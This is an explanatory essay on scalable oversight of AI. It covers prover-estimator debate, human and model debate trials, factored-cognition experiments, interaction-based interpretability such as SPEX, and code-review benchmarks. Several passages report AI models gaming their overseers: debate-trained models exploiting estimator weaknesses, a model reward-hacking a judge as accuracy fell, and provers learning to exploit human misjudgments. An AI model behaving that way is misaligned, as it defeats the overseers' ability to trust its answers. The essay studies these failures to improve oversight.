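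Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most studies find that a drug works. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that it does. If two of those 8 are wrong, there is no longer a majority. The most efficient way to overturn the conclusion is to choose the two wrong studies at random. Each of the 8 is then wrong with probability 1/4, but the conclusion always changes, so it is four times as likely to be wrong as any one of them, and ρ = 4. With 1,200 studies and the same two-thirds majority, ρ is still 4.

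If the conclusion needs all 12 sub-claims, a single error changes it. If that error is placed at random, each sub-claim is wrong with probability 1/12, so ρ = 12. In general, a true conjunction of *q* claims has ρ = *q*. The parity of *q* bits also has ρ = *q*, because flipping any one bit reverses it.

An honest prover with a ρ-stable argument can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. The two kinds of argument compare as follows for three levels and 12 sub-claims at each step.

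| | 8 of 12 sub-claims agree | All 12 sub-claims must hold |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 4 | 12 |
| Guaranteed payoff, 1/ρ⁴ | 1/256 | 1/20,736 |
| Debates needed for a useful training signal, on the order of ρ³ | 64 | 1,728 |

For the conjunction, 1,728 is also the number of claims at the bottom of the tree, so debate does no better than picking branches at random.

The payoff matters because it has to separate honest provers from dishonest ones. A prover who answers half of the questions correctly gets, on average, at most half of the guaranteed payoff plus some slack. Bob can reduce the slack by using more computation, but the amount he needs in the theorem grows with the inverse square of the slack. The conjunction's payoff is 81 times smaller, so he needs 6,561 times as much computation for the same relative precision.

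The computation Bob needs is also exponential in the number of sub-claims per step, because he has to consider every combination of answers. The bound contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is about 69 billion for *q* = 12 and grows eightfold with each further sub-claim. The theorem is therefore useful only when each step has a few sub-claims. This is an upper limit, so a better strategy for Bob might need less computation.

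Another gap between the theorem and practice is that the proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. It shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds it.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

The protocol requires stability to approve true answers, but not to reject false ones. If Alice has only unstable arguments for her answer, Bob can keep her payoff low whether the answer is true or false. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects the answer in both.

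An overseer who uses prover-estimator debate loses some correct answers but doesn't have to know in advance which arguments are stable. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if many unstable ones exist, and training rewards her for finding it. But where no stable argument exists, the problem that Barnes and Christiano described remains. They wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, whereas the protocol protects the overseer from obfuscated arguments by rejecting both kinds.

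"Safe" also has a limited meaning here. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so an individual wrong answer can still get through. It assumes that Bob can draw on the same abilities as Alice and that human judgments at the bottom of the tree are a good standard. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, Alice can learn to exploit that, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such errors among the problems they have not solved.

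A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes the first of these limits. Alice states which of her sub-claims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a sub-claim to pursue. If Alice says that 8 of 12 studies support the drug when most do not, at least two of those 8 claims are false, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false one by picking at random. Over three levels his chance is at least 1/64, so about 290 repetitions catch a lie with 99% probability. If the rules allowed conjunctions of 12 sub-claims, he would need about 8,000 repetitions.

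This works for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the older protocol Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. But the new protocol covers exactly the same class of stable problems, and Li and colleagues prove that this is hard to improve on. Any protocol that uses human judgment only through verdicts needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions to find a flawed sub-claim. Doing better would require knowing something about how people reach their verdicts, just as algebra makes some wide problems easy by using the content of their conditions.

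### Trials with people and trained models

The theorems describe ideal players, but Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator started as copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to those verdicts, while the prover learned to maximise its reward. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play, rather than learning to reason truthfully.

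Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't just a matter of scale. That is hard to establish with such small models, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training. They also represented stability by checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote. This makes the verdict on that claim more reliable, but an argument that needs every sub-claim is as unstable as before. Their result suggests that incentives that are good in theory may fail in training, but it is a weaker test of whether stable arguments help.

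Other trials used simpler forms of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics problems, with another model as judge. When they trained a single model for the judge's approval, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this effect. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which only one AI advises the judge, on code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only when the judge was already fairly capable. In an earlier version of the paper, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rounds changed little. That is encouraging for an overseer who wants a second opinion, but it is little evidence about long recursive arguments, which depend on the later rounds.

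Trials with people have had mixed results. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a trial for which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. Judges who had not read a story answered questions about it significantly better with debate than with consultancy, though the trial covered only one kind of task. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple oversight protocols and found no overall advantage for either. In the main experiment, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. If judges in a debate react similarly, their errors will tend to favour the AI, and a protocol that uses their verdicts as the standard will not correct for this bias.

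### Many weak pieces of evidence and long chains

Stability limits how fast errors grow up the tree. Suppose each of the 1,728 claims at the bottom is wrong with probability 0.1%. If every step is a two-thirds majority, the final conclusion is wrong with probability at most 6.4%, even if the errors are correlated. If every step needs all of its sub-claims and the errors are independent, the conclusion rests on at least one false claim with probability 82%.

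Regrouping a long chain doesn't help much. Alice could join its steps in pairs, which lowers ρ to 2 and means Bob's estimates take far less work. But she then needs 11 levels to cover 1,728 steps, and 2¹¹ is 2,048.

Debate therefore suits judgments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence much better than judgments that rest on long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might treat the two differently. Debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, where a computer can check every step, and use debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. For a pull request, the coder could supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

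How much debate helps depends on the margin as well as the kind of evidence. Li and colleagues consider a claim supported by 50 of 99 papers. It rests on many pieces of evidence, but a single bad paper among the 50 would overturn it, so ρ = 50. Debate helps an overseer with a close call almost as little as it does with a chain of 50 steps.

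## Experiments that split up a judgment or take it apart

Factored cognition and debate both assume that people who each see a small part of a problem can reach a sound verdict together. Researchers can test this by dividing a task and counting how often the answer is right. They can also take a judge that gives immediate verdicts, usually a trained model, and remove parts of its input to find out which parts it combines.

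### Programming in ten-minute turns

In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took part in a relay that Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. They worked on problems from the website Project Euler, which need some mathematics and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to somebody new to the problem. Time was the only limit on the players. Unlike the workers in Ought's question trees, they could see the whole problem and everything earlier players had written.

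The players spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. The researchers estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 problems. The comparison is rough, since there was no control group of solo programmers and 15 of the problems never had a chain of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one player working alone.

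The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code recorded the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. The whole fault was in one line, but a player checking that line could recognise it only if she knew what the line was for. As one participant commented afterwards, finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was rarely enough for that.

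The same participant sometimes opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Much of the loss therefore came from handing over context, and some of it was avoidable. Players began to label their notes so that others would know what to skip, and a few used their turns to tidy up and write out the next steps. A more practised team might have done much better on the same problems.

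### Judging film reviews one step at a time

A later experiment was closer to factored cognition because it hid most of the material from each judge. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert that could be 5,000 characters long. For each review, one expert wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations, and argued for it using sub-claims and short quotes, even if it was false. A second expert added quotes that counted against the claim.

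Each judge saw one step of the argument, at most about 600 characters, and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. The main analysis covers 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
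| The claim with quotes for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps of a two-level argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so these results are modest. They also depend on the pass mark, which the researchers chose for each row after seeing the data. With another pass mark, the accuracy for two-level arguments fell to 55%. Two-level arguments received about 32 judgments on average, and under the best pass mark almost any one judge could cause an argument to be rejected by giving an estimate well below 23%. Ought didn't claim that two-level arguments did better than one-level arguments.

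We also can't tell from the experiment how much accuracy was lost by splitting up the judgment. The people in the top row had no evidence, so they aren't a baseline for undivided judgment. The experts who read whole reviews supplied the right answers, which makes them 100% accurate by definition. A better comparison would need a separate group of ordinary judges who read the full review.

The errors are more informative than the totals. Ought examined the errors made under a single pass mark, which accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. One of the false claims it accepted was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes, from Ebert's review, called the characters "kids" and "brats", but Ebert was commenting on immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review showed that the characters were older (one had finished college), but the second expert couldn't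 fit these details into a short quote.

In eight of the nine false claims they accepted, judges did not notice that some key evidence was missing. This happened partly because the rules allowed the second expert to object only by quoting the review, and a quote cannot show that something is absent. Letting that expert write a one-sentence objection might have prevented several of these errors without making anyone read more of the review.

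Six of the 12 rejected true claims had a different problem, because the evidence for them was indirect. A critic can make it obvious that a film is good by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, without a single sentence of praise. These claims are the best evidence in the experiment for a judgment that depends on the whole, but a better split might still work. One worker could rate the tone of each sentence and another could add up the ratings, which would be enough if the overall impression is roughly a sum of small effects. If the tone of one sentence reverses the meaning of another three paragraphs earlier, adding up ratings would fail and the task would need a different breakdown. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, so the reviews themselves were not always the cause.

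Poor decomposition and an indivisible judgment can therefore produce the same score. To tell them apart, researchers could make the trees deeper and see whether accuracy keeps rising towards that of people who read everything. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5, but the experiment stopped at depth 2. Large trees take a lot of labour. In earlier tree experiments, Ought (2018) tried to reduce this labour by having "oracles", people with full background information and unlimited budgets, answer the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. Ordinary participants answered the rest. This lets a small team do more, but someone has to guess in advance which sub-questions will reveal least.

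### Masking parts of an input

To study how a trained judge reaches a verdict, researchers can mask parts of its input and watch how the output changes. Successfully splitting the judgment into parts doesn't show how the judge works, even when the parts lead to the same verdict.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A model scores how positive the sentence is, then a program masks some of the words with a placeholder and has the model score it again. Suppose for simplicity that the score is +2 if "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −2 if only one of them is present. Averaged over the four cases, masking either word makes no difference, so the whole effect comes from the pair. The effect is the parity of the two words, which has interaction order 2.

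SPEX explains a model's scores as a sum of terms like this one, for single words, pairs, triples and so on. The sum adds a term's weight if an even number of the term's words are missing and subtracts it if the number is odd. For *n* words there are 2ⁿ possible terms, which together reproduce every score exactly, so the useful test is how closely a short list of them reproduces the scores.

Finding the right short list is hard because 100 words contain about 75 million groups of five. SPEX avoids trying them all by using methods from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels. It chooses the masks so that each strong term leaves a recognisable pattern in the scores. This takes about 31,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 parts and about 43,000 for one with 1,000. SPEX can fail if the model's output doesn't depend mainly on a few strong terms.

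Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and on DROP and HotpotQA, two sets of questions about written passages. Each percentage below is the share of the variation in scores across random masks that one kind of sum reproduces.

| Material | Length | Single effects only | With interactions | Average number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 84% | 100% | 370 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 59% | 71% | 82 |
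| DROP | 32–63 words | 29% | 58% | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 48% | 55% | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 38% | 87% | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 53% | 63% | 73 |

Interactions matter, especially for HotpotQA, where the answer often requires facts from two or three sentences. The sums need few terms. For a review of well over a thousand words, 82 terms capture most of the variation.

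But they miss 29% of it for the longest reviews and 45% for the longest DROP passages. The remainder could come from interactions among many parts, many weak effects, or errors in the estimates. Kang and colleagues say that most interactions involve fewer than five parts, but they set the search to handle about five at most, so SPEX would have had trouble finding an interaction among 12 parts.

The random masks are another reason for caution, because they remove half of the parts on average. The fit therefore mostly describes how a model responds to mangled text, but an overseer wants to know how it judges the complete text. The models were also small, even by the standards of 2025. A compact classifier scored the reviews, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered the questions.

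### Whether large interactions leave traces

A reviewer could more easily find a dangerous combination of five parts if some of the pairs and triples inside it already looked suspicious. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. When one part at a time was removed from the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest.

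ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reduce the number of model runs. It fits decision trees to the masked scores, since trees are good at building up from single parts to larger groups, and then extracts the interactions from the trees. It matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and about 200 terms were enough to keep almost all of the trees' accuracy.

The saving depends on the hierarchy. In simulations, the trees did badly on functions with a few strong interactions but no interactions among subsets of the same parts. Parity, as in the simplified "never fails" example, is the extreme case. If a model's worst failures have this form, a method that starts from single parts and pairs may be poorly suited to finding them.

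*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX that computes the chosen interaction measure directly from the trees. ProxySPEX first converts the trees into parity terms and keeps only the strongest, enough to account for 95% of the total squared weight. It approaches ProxySHAP's results as it keeps more terms, but needs much more computation to do so. The speed comparison covers interactions of order 1, 2 and 3, so it adds little evidence about whether larger interactions exist.

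Other papers also report short lists of strong interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found them in 20 randomly chosen inputs for each combination of model and dataset. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found the same pattern in about a dozen models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. However, its theoretical explanation assumes that interactions above some order vanish, so the explanation isn't independent evidence that they do.

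"Sparse" can also mean either a small share of the possible interactions or a small number of them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% of interactions are enough to match a model's output closely on every possible masked version of an input. Testing every version is feasible only if the input has few parts. If the share stayed at 3% as inputs grew, the list would grow exponentially, from about 30 interactions for ten parts to 32 million for 30 parts. SPEX's lists got shorter for longer inputs, which is much better for an overseer, although the fit usually got worse too.

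### A short explanation of one verdict

An overseer can't replace a learned evaluation with its list of interactions, because the list describes only one input. The next review has different words and needs a new list, which takes thousands more model runs. Suppose a judge knows the effect of a million phrases, and each review contains a handful of them. Each verdict could be explained briefly, but a rulebook covering all the verdicts would need a million entries.

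The reverse can also happen, as with parity, which has a high interaction order but a short rule. A judgment's interaction order therefore doesn't determine how much work it takes to reconstruct.

Kang and colleagues give an example in which two models make the same mistake for apparently different reasons. They altered the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. This removed any reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. One of the strongest interactions between words involved both uses of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever", and it pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

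The small Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time. Its interactions pointed to other words, including "you haven't yet" in a closing remark that the person at the lever hadn't stretched. That remark is, if anything, another reason to leave the lever alone. When the researchers deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. So the list of interactions led to a test that anyone could repeat, which is an advantage over a verdict alone. But one model's list would have been a poor guide to the other model, even on the same text.

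People also find the lists hard to read. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-part interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators produced flat lists, without indicating how the items combine. Agreement with such a list shows that SPEX found the relevant material, but not that people would recognise the interaction as a reason for the answer.

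### Paying for intuition with search

Splitting a task shows whether one particular breakdown works, and masking shows which parts of an input affect the verdict. Neither measures how much work it would take to reconstruct a judgment without intuition. Board games come closer to measuring this, because a player can make up for weak judgment by looking further ahead.

Suppose every position in a game allows 30 moves. A program that examines all sequences of four moves must evaluate 810,000 final positions. If a better-trained program plays equally well after looking only at the current position, its extra training has replaced about 810,000 evaluations. Searching two moves further would raise that number to 729 million. Clever search skips most of these sequences, so the actual number may be far lower, much as a good order of removal reduces the work on a dependency graph.

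This measures how much search a better intuition saves compared with a worse one. It doesn't quite show how much search it would take to replace intuition with reasons, because the searching program still relies on a learned evaluation at the end of each sequence. Games have fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so researchers can tell when two players are equally strong. For a strategic plan, somebody would first have to decide what counts as a move, and there may never be a result that everyone accepts as a win.

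## Code review: benchmarks that record where a defect can be seen

Code review leaves better records than most judgments. A project's history shows which change introduced a bug, what reviewers wrote about it and which lines later fixed it. Researchers can use this history to label each defect by how much of the program a reviewer had to read to notice it. The labels show roughly how often a local check is enough.

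### Comments labelled by the context they need

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 review comments on 200 pull requests from 50 popular open-source projects. At least two engineers independently checked each comment and recorded what a reviewer would need to read to make it. A team of six settled disagreements. The last column of the table shows how many of these comments GPT-5.2 also made when it saw only the pull request's title and description and one block of changed lines at a time.

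| What the reviewer must read | Comments | Share | Found by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block of changed lines | 754 | 50% | 51% |
| The file containing it | 518 | 34% | 44% |
| Other files, or the pull request's description | 233 | 15% | 43% |

On these labels, about 85% of comments need nothing beyond a single file. But the list may favour defects that are easy to see. Only 391 comments came from human reviewers. Language models proposed the other 1,114, which the engineers then verified. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, object that a list made this way can't measure performance on bugs that the models fail to notice. Six models worked on the list, but 1,027 comments were each found by only one model, and none by more than three. Searchers who overlap so little have usually missed a lot, so there are probably many bugs that the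 models didn't notice.

Zhang and colleagues also left out pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, saying that people can't review them effectively. The Bun pull request changed about a million lines.

The comments also vary widely in importance. One is about an empty function called "cleanup", and another is about a logging message that might slow the program down. Engineers classed 709 of the 1,505 comments as code defects and 626 as problems of maintainability or readability. So the 50% is a share of all issues worth mentioning, and it could be quite different for serious bugs alone.

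GPT-5.2 found 43% of the comments that supposedly needed the rest of the repository (the project's complete code), though it saw none of that code. The description was probably enough for some of these, and the model may have guessed others from similar code in its training data. Only 7% of its comments matched anything on the list, so it was guessing freely. This suggests that a reviewer may need much less material to suspect a defect than to confirm it, as in the pull request used to illustrate debate.

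When models could explore the repository, they made far fewer comments, and most no longer did worst on defects that required other files to detect. These results are hard to interpret because some of the printed figures are inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has an overall detection rate of 10.1%, although its rate is at least 11.9% at every level of context.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) has a worse problem of this kind. It sorts 350 pull requests by whether the evidence for an issue lies in the changed lines, elsewhere in the same file or in other files. It reports the split as 34%, 40% and 26% in one passage, and as 66.3%, 21.4% and 12.3% in a later one. The later figures come with counts, but neither split is safe to use as an estimate. The method also relies on whether a reviewer's comment pointed at changed lines, but a reviewer can attach a comment to a changed line after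 reading five other files to work out what was wrong with it.

### Bugs that people later fixed

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two proprietary repositories at one large company. Human reviewers pointed out about half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged into the main program. The rest were found after merging. For those, the researchers traced the lines that were later changed to fix the bug back to the pull request that had introduced them.

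In each task, an AI agent gets the repository as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted, and isn't told that there is a bug. It can search the code and run programs, then lists its findings, most severe first. Three language models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected with the material available.

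The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. An agent that caught half of the other bugs would therefore catch about 72% of the visible ones. This comparison adjusts for the size of the change, the severity of the bug and several other factors, but it is still a correlation. A language model also assigned the visibility labels, which agreed with human labels reasonably well but far from perfectly.

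Only 46.1% of the bugs in the open-source repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the proprietary ones. The same agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the proprietary code, but the difference in visibility explained only a fifth of the gap. The company's code was also absent from the models' training data, and judging it often required knowledge of the business. An overseer of proprietary code who relies on results from public code will probably overestimate how much of her review she can do from the changed lines alone, and how well an agent will do it.

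Larger changes were harder to review. Each standard deviation increase in the number of changed lines (on a logarithmic scale) lowered the odds of catching the bug by about 40%, which would take an agent from 50% to 37%. Changes that mixed source code with tests or configuration were also harder. Repository size had no significant effect after adjustment for these factors. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer usually needs the code around a change and not the whole repository, which is consistent with a sparse dependency graph. This may not hold for the very largest codebases. The open-source repositories averaged about 3,000 source files, while the proprietary ones averaged more than 100,000. There were only two proprietary repositories, so the effect of their size can't be separated from the effects of everything else about the company.

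The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, had the known bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of the open-source tasks, at about $3 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.7% five months earlier. Yang and colleagues compare this with 50% for human reviewers, but the human figure follows from how they built the benchmark. Whatever their skill, reviewers score 100% on the bugs they pointed out before merging and zero on those found later. The agent caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a more useful result.

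One experiment in the same paper resembles factored cognition. A copy of GPT-5.6 Sol picked several directions to explore, sent sub-agents to follow them and combined what they found. Compared with a single agent, this caught fewer of the bugs that people had noticed before merging (61.9% against 65.6%) but more of those they had missed (55.0% against 49.0%), and it cost more than three times as much. Asking a single agent to be more comprehensive improved both figures by at least five points and cost slightly less. Dividing up the review may help with bugs that need a wider search, but in this experiment a single agent achieved most of the same gain.

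The agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail at diagnosis more than at finding the code. I would put less weight on this than they do. -- 

The file containing the bug is normally one of the changed files, which any reviewer would open. The figure doesn't measure whether the agent also opened the other files it needed to understand why the code was wrong.

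The models missed some bugs because they trusted what was written nearby. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because the comment beside it and the pull request's description both described the intended behavior. In another, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Agents found other bugs only by running code. Opus 5 downloaded about 25 archived web pages, ran a video downloader's code on them and found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested. The agents rarely used this kind of outcome check, and running code took up 8% of their turns.

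CRBugBench probably undercounts bugs that arise from several changes together. When the researchers traced bugs back to pull requests, they kept the cases where a single one accounted for the largest share of the repaired lines. A bug caused by two changes that were each harmless alone would tend to rank low and drop out. The benchmark also omits bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

### How much of the program a reviewer uses

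*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments by human reviewers on pull requests written by AI agents and found that 6.5% named an existing item elsewhere in the repository. One reviewer, for example, suggested that some documentation feature a different function, which was defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, with most of the rise between small and medium-sized repositories. This doesn't contradict CRBugBench, because the study measured what reviewers mentioned, not whether they caught bugs. The 6.5% probably understates how often reviewers draw on the rest of the repository, because the method misses many references and a reviewer can use a file without naming it.

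Agents that repair bugs leave a record of the files they open. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted these files for successful repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of its successful repairs and at most three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to open more files, but still opened at most three in 55.7% of its successful repairs.

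Those numbers may make the agents look better than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the problems are increasingly contaminated, meaning they appear in models' training data. A model that remembers a repository doesn't need to open its files. Successful repairs are also likely to be the easier ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues then rearranged the repositories without changing what the programs did. They moved constants into separate files, added decoy files and replaced direct links between files with chains of four intermediate ones. Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files opened rose from about 5 to 13.

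None of this makes the problems exponentially harder, because a chain of four files has very low width and a reviewer can follow it by opening one file after another. When the researchers removed one link from a chain, GPT-5 restored it only 11% of the time. With a written summary of how the files were connected, it succeeded 82% of the time. The summary described the researchers' own alterations, so it contained part of the answer. Even so, the result suggests that these agents mainly lacked a usable dependency graph, and that someone who has one can make a hard review much easier.

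Judging some defects also requires knowing what happened earlier in the review. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested models on reviews with several rounds of comments and revisions, where a reviewer has to know whether a problem is new, still open, fixed or has returned. The models did worse as the number of rounds increased. But a list of open problems, updated after each round, would contain most of what a reviewer needs to remember.

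### Whether non-local bugs are expensive to find

A bug that a reviewer can't see in the changed lines may still take little work to find. Suppose a change affects one file, and 20 other files use it or are used by it. There are 20 pairs to check if the bug involves the changed file and one of those, and 190 groups of three if it involves the changed file and two of them. These numbers are the same whether the repository has 3,000 files or 100,000, as long as somebody knows which 20 files matter. Even without that knowledge, checking all pairs is a global check that takes little work.

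The number of tests needed depends more on how many conditions must hold at once for the program to fail. The table again uses a program with 30 on/off settings, with every setting chosen at random in each test. It shows how many tests give at least a 95% chance of trying every possible combination of a given number of settings.

| Settings that must combine to cause a failure | Combinations to cover | Random tests needed |
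|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,740 | about 40 |
| 3 | 32,480 | about 100 |
| 6 | 38 million | about 1,300 |

Such a small number of tests is enough because each one covers 435 pairs of settings and nearly 600,000 groups of six. But if a failure occurs only when all 30 settings are in particular positions, 1,300 tests have about a one in 800,000 chance of finding it, and ruling it out would take about a billion tests.

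The labels in these code review benchmarks record where the evidence for a bug lies, so they don't show how many conditions a typical bug needs. A bug that spans three files might need one condition or ten. Bun's block size fault needed only three: a small block size, an old off-by-one error and a project with enough files to reach the limit. Over a million test assertions still missed it, because a test had to be large enough to trigger it. Real programs take numbers, text and files as input, so testers have to guess which values matter before they can cover their combinations.

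### Threads that run at the same time

The number of cases to check explicitly can grow very quickly when a program does several things at once. A thread is a sequence of steps that runs alongside others, and the computer may switch between threads after any step. Suppose two threads each add one to a shared counter by reading it and then writing back the new value. A reviewer who reads either thread alone will find nothing wrong, but in four of the six possible orders of these steps, both threads read the counter before either writes to it, so one addition is lost.

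Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and three threads of 10 steps each in about 5.6 trillion.

Model checkers, programs that search through everything a system could do, avoid trying most of these orders. If two neighbouring steps from different threads use different data, swapping them makes no difference, so the checker needs to try only one order. If only three of the 10 steps in each thread touch shared data, there are 20 ways to order those steps, and if only one step in each thread does, there are two.

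A checker can also keep a running note, as in the parity example, because what happens next depends on how far each thread has got and what is in memory, not on how the program reached that point. Two threads of 10 steps each have only 121 combinations of positions, but ten such threads have about 26 billion, and the contents of memory can multiply either number. In the worst case, the checker's work therefore grows exponentially with the number of threads. The less the threads share, the more of this work the checker can avoid.

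Programmers can also prevent this problem by design. If a thread must hold a lock before it uses the counter, and only one thread can hold the lock at a time, no addition is lost. A reviewer then only has to check that each piece of code that uses the counter takes the lock first. Two threads can still get stuck if each waits for a lock that the other holds. Requiring every thread to take locks in the same order prevents this, and a reviewer can check that rule locally too. An overseer could reasonably refuse a change whose safety depends on thousands of interleavings and ask for one that follows such rules.

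### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

Tests check what a program does in the cases somebody thought of. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, also have to work with the code afterwards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. LeadDev adds that the researchers mixed in good human-written changes without telling the maintainers which were which. METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, so the result doesn't simply reflect fussy reviewers.

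The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, couldn't revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what they can do.

At most part of the rejected half depended on judging the whole, since many of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, according to The Decoder. daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, also lists code quality and damage to unrelated code among the reasons for rejection. Better tests could catch much of the faulty behaviour, including the damage elsewhere. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one particular change can also be too strict for judging other solutions to the same problem.

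An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows how the maintainers' judgment might be made explicit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the problems, give or take 19 points. METR also scored changes for separate kinds of fault, such as missing documentation and bad formatting, and counted a change as ready to merge only if it had none of them. Most of these faults are easy to check one at a time, but reviewers still need general experience to judge whether code is verbose, brittle or hard to maintain, so the checklist limits where learned judgment is needed without removing it.

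In CRBugBench, human reviewers had a clear relative advantage on maintainability problems, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. Some of the human advantage may come from how the researchers collected the bugs. Users report crashes but rarely report code that is awkward to modify, so most of the recorded maintainability problems are probably ones that a human reviewer had already found.

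Parts of the judgment can be checked. Research that Farrag cites found that reviewers of OpenStack, a large project, often flagged signs of decaying architecture such as duplicated functions. A reviewer can find a duplicate by comparing the new function with each existing one. Unwritten conventions are harder to check because a reviewer has to infer them from the whole codebase, but once someone writes a convention down, others can check code against it locally.

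Judging whether a design is easy to maintain is largely a forecast, because it depends on which changes people will want to make over the next few years. A reviewer can test a design against a few likely changes by counting the files each would affect, but she has to choose those changes herself, and no one can check her choices against the project's actual history until much later.

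## Summaries of long documents: studies of local and document-wide errors

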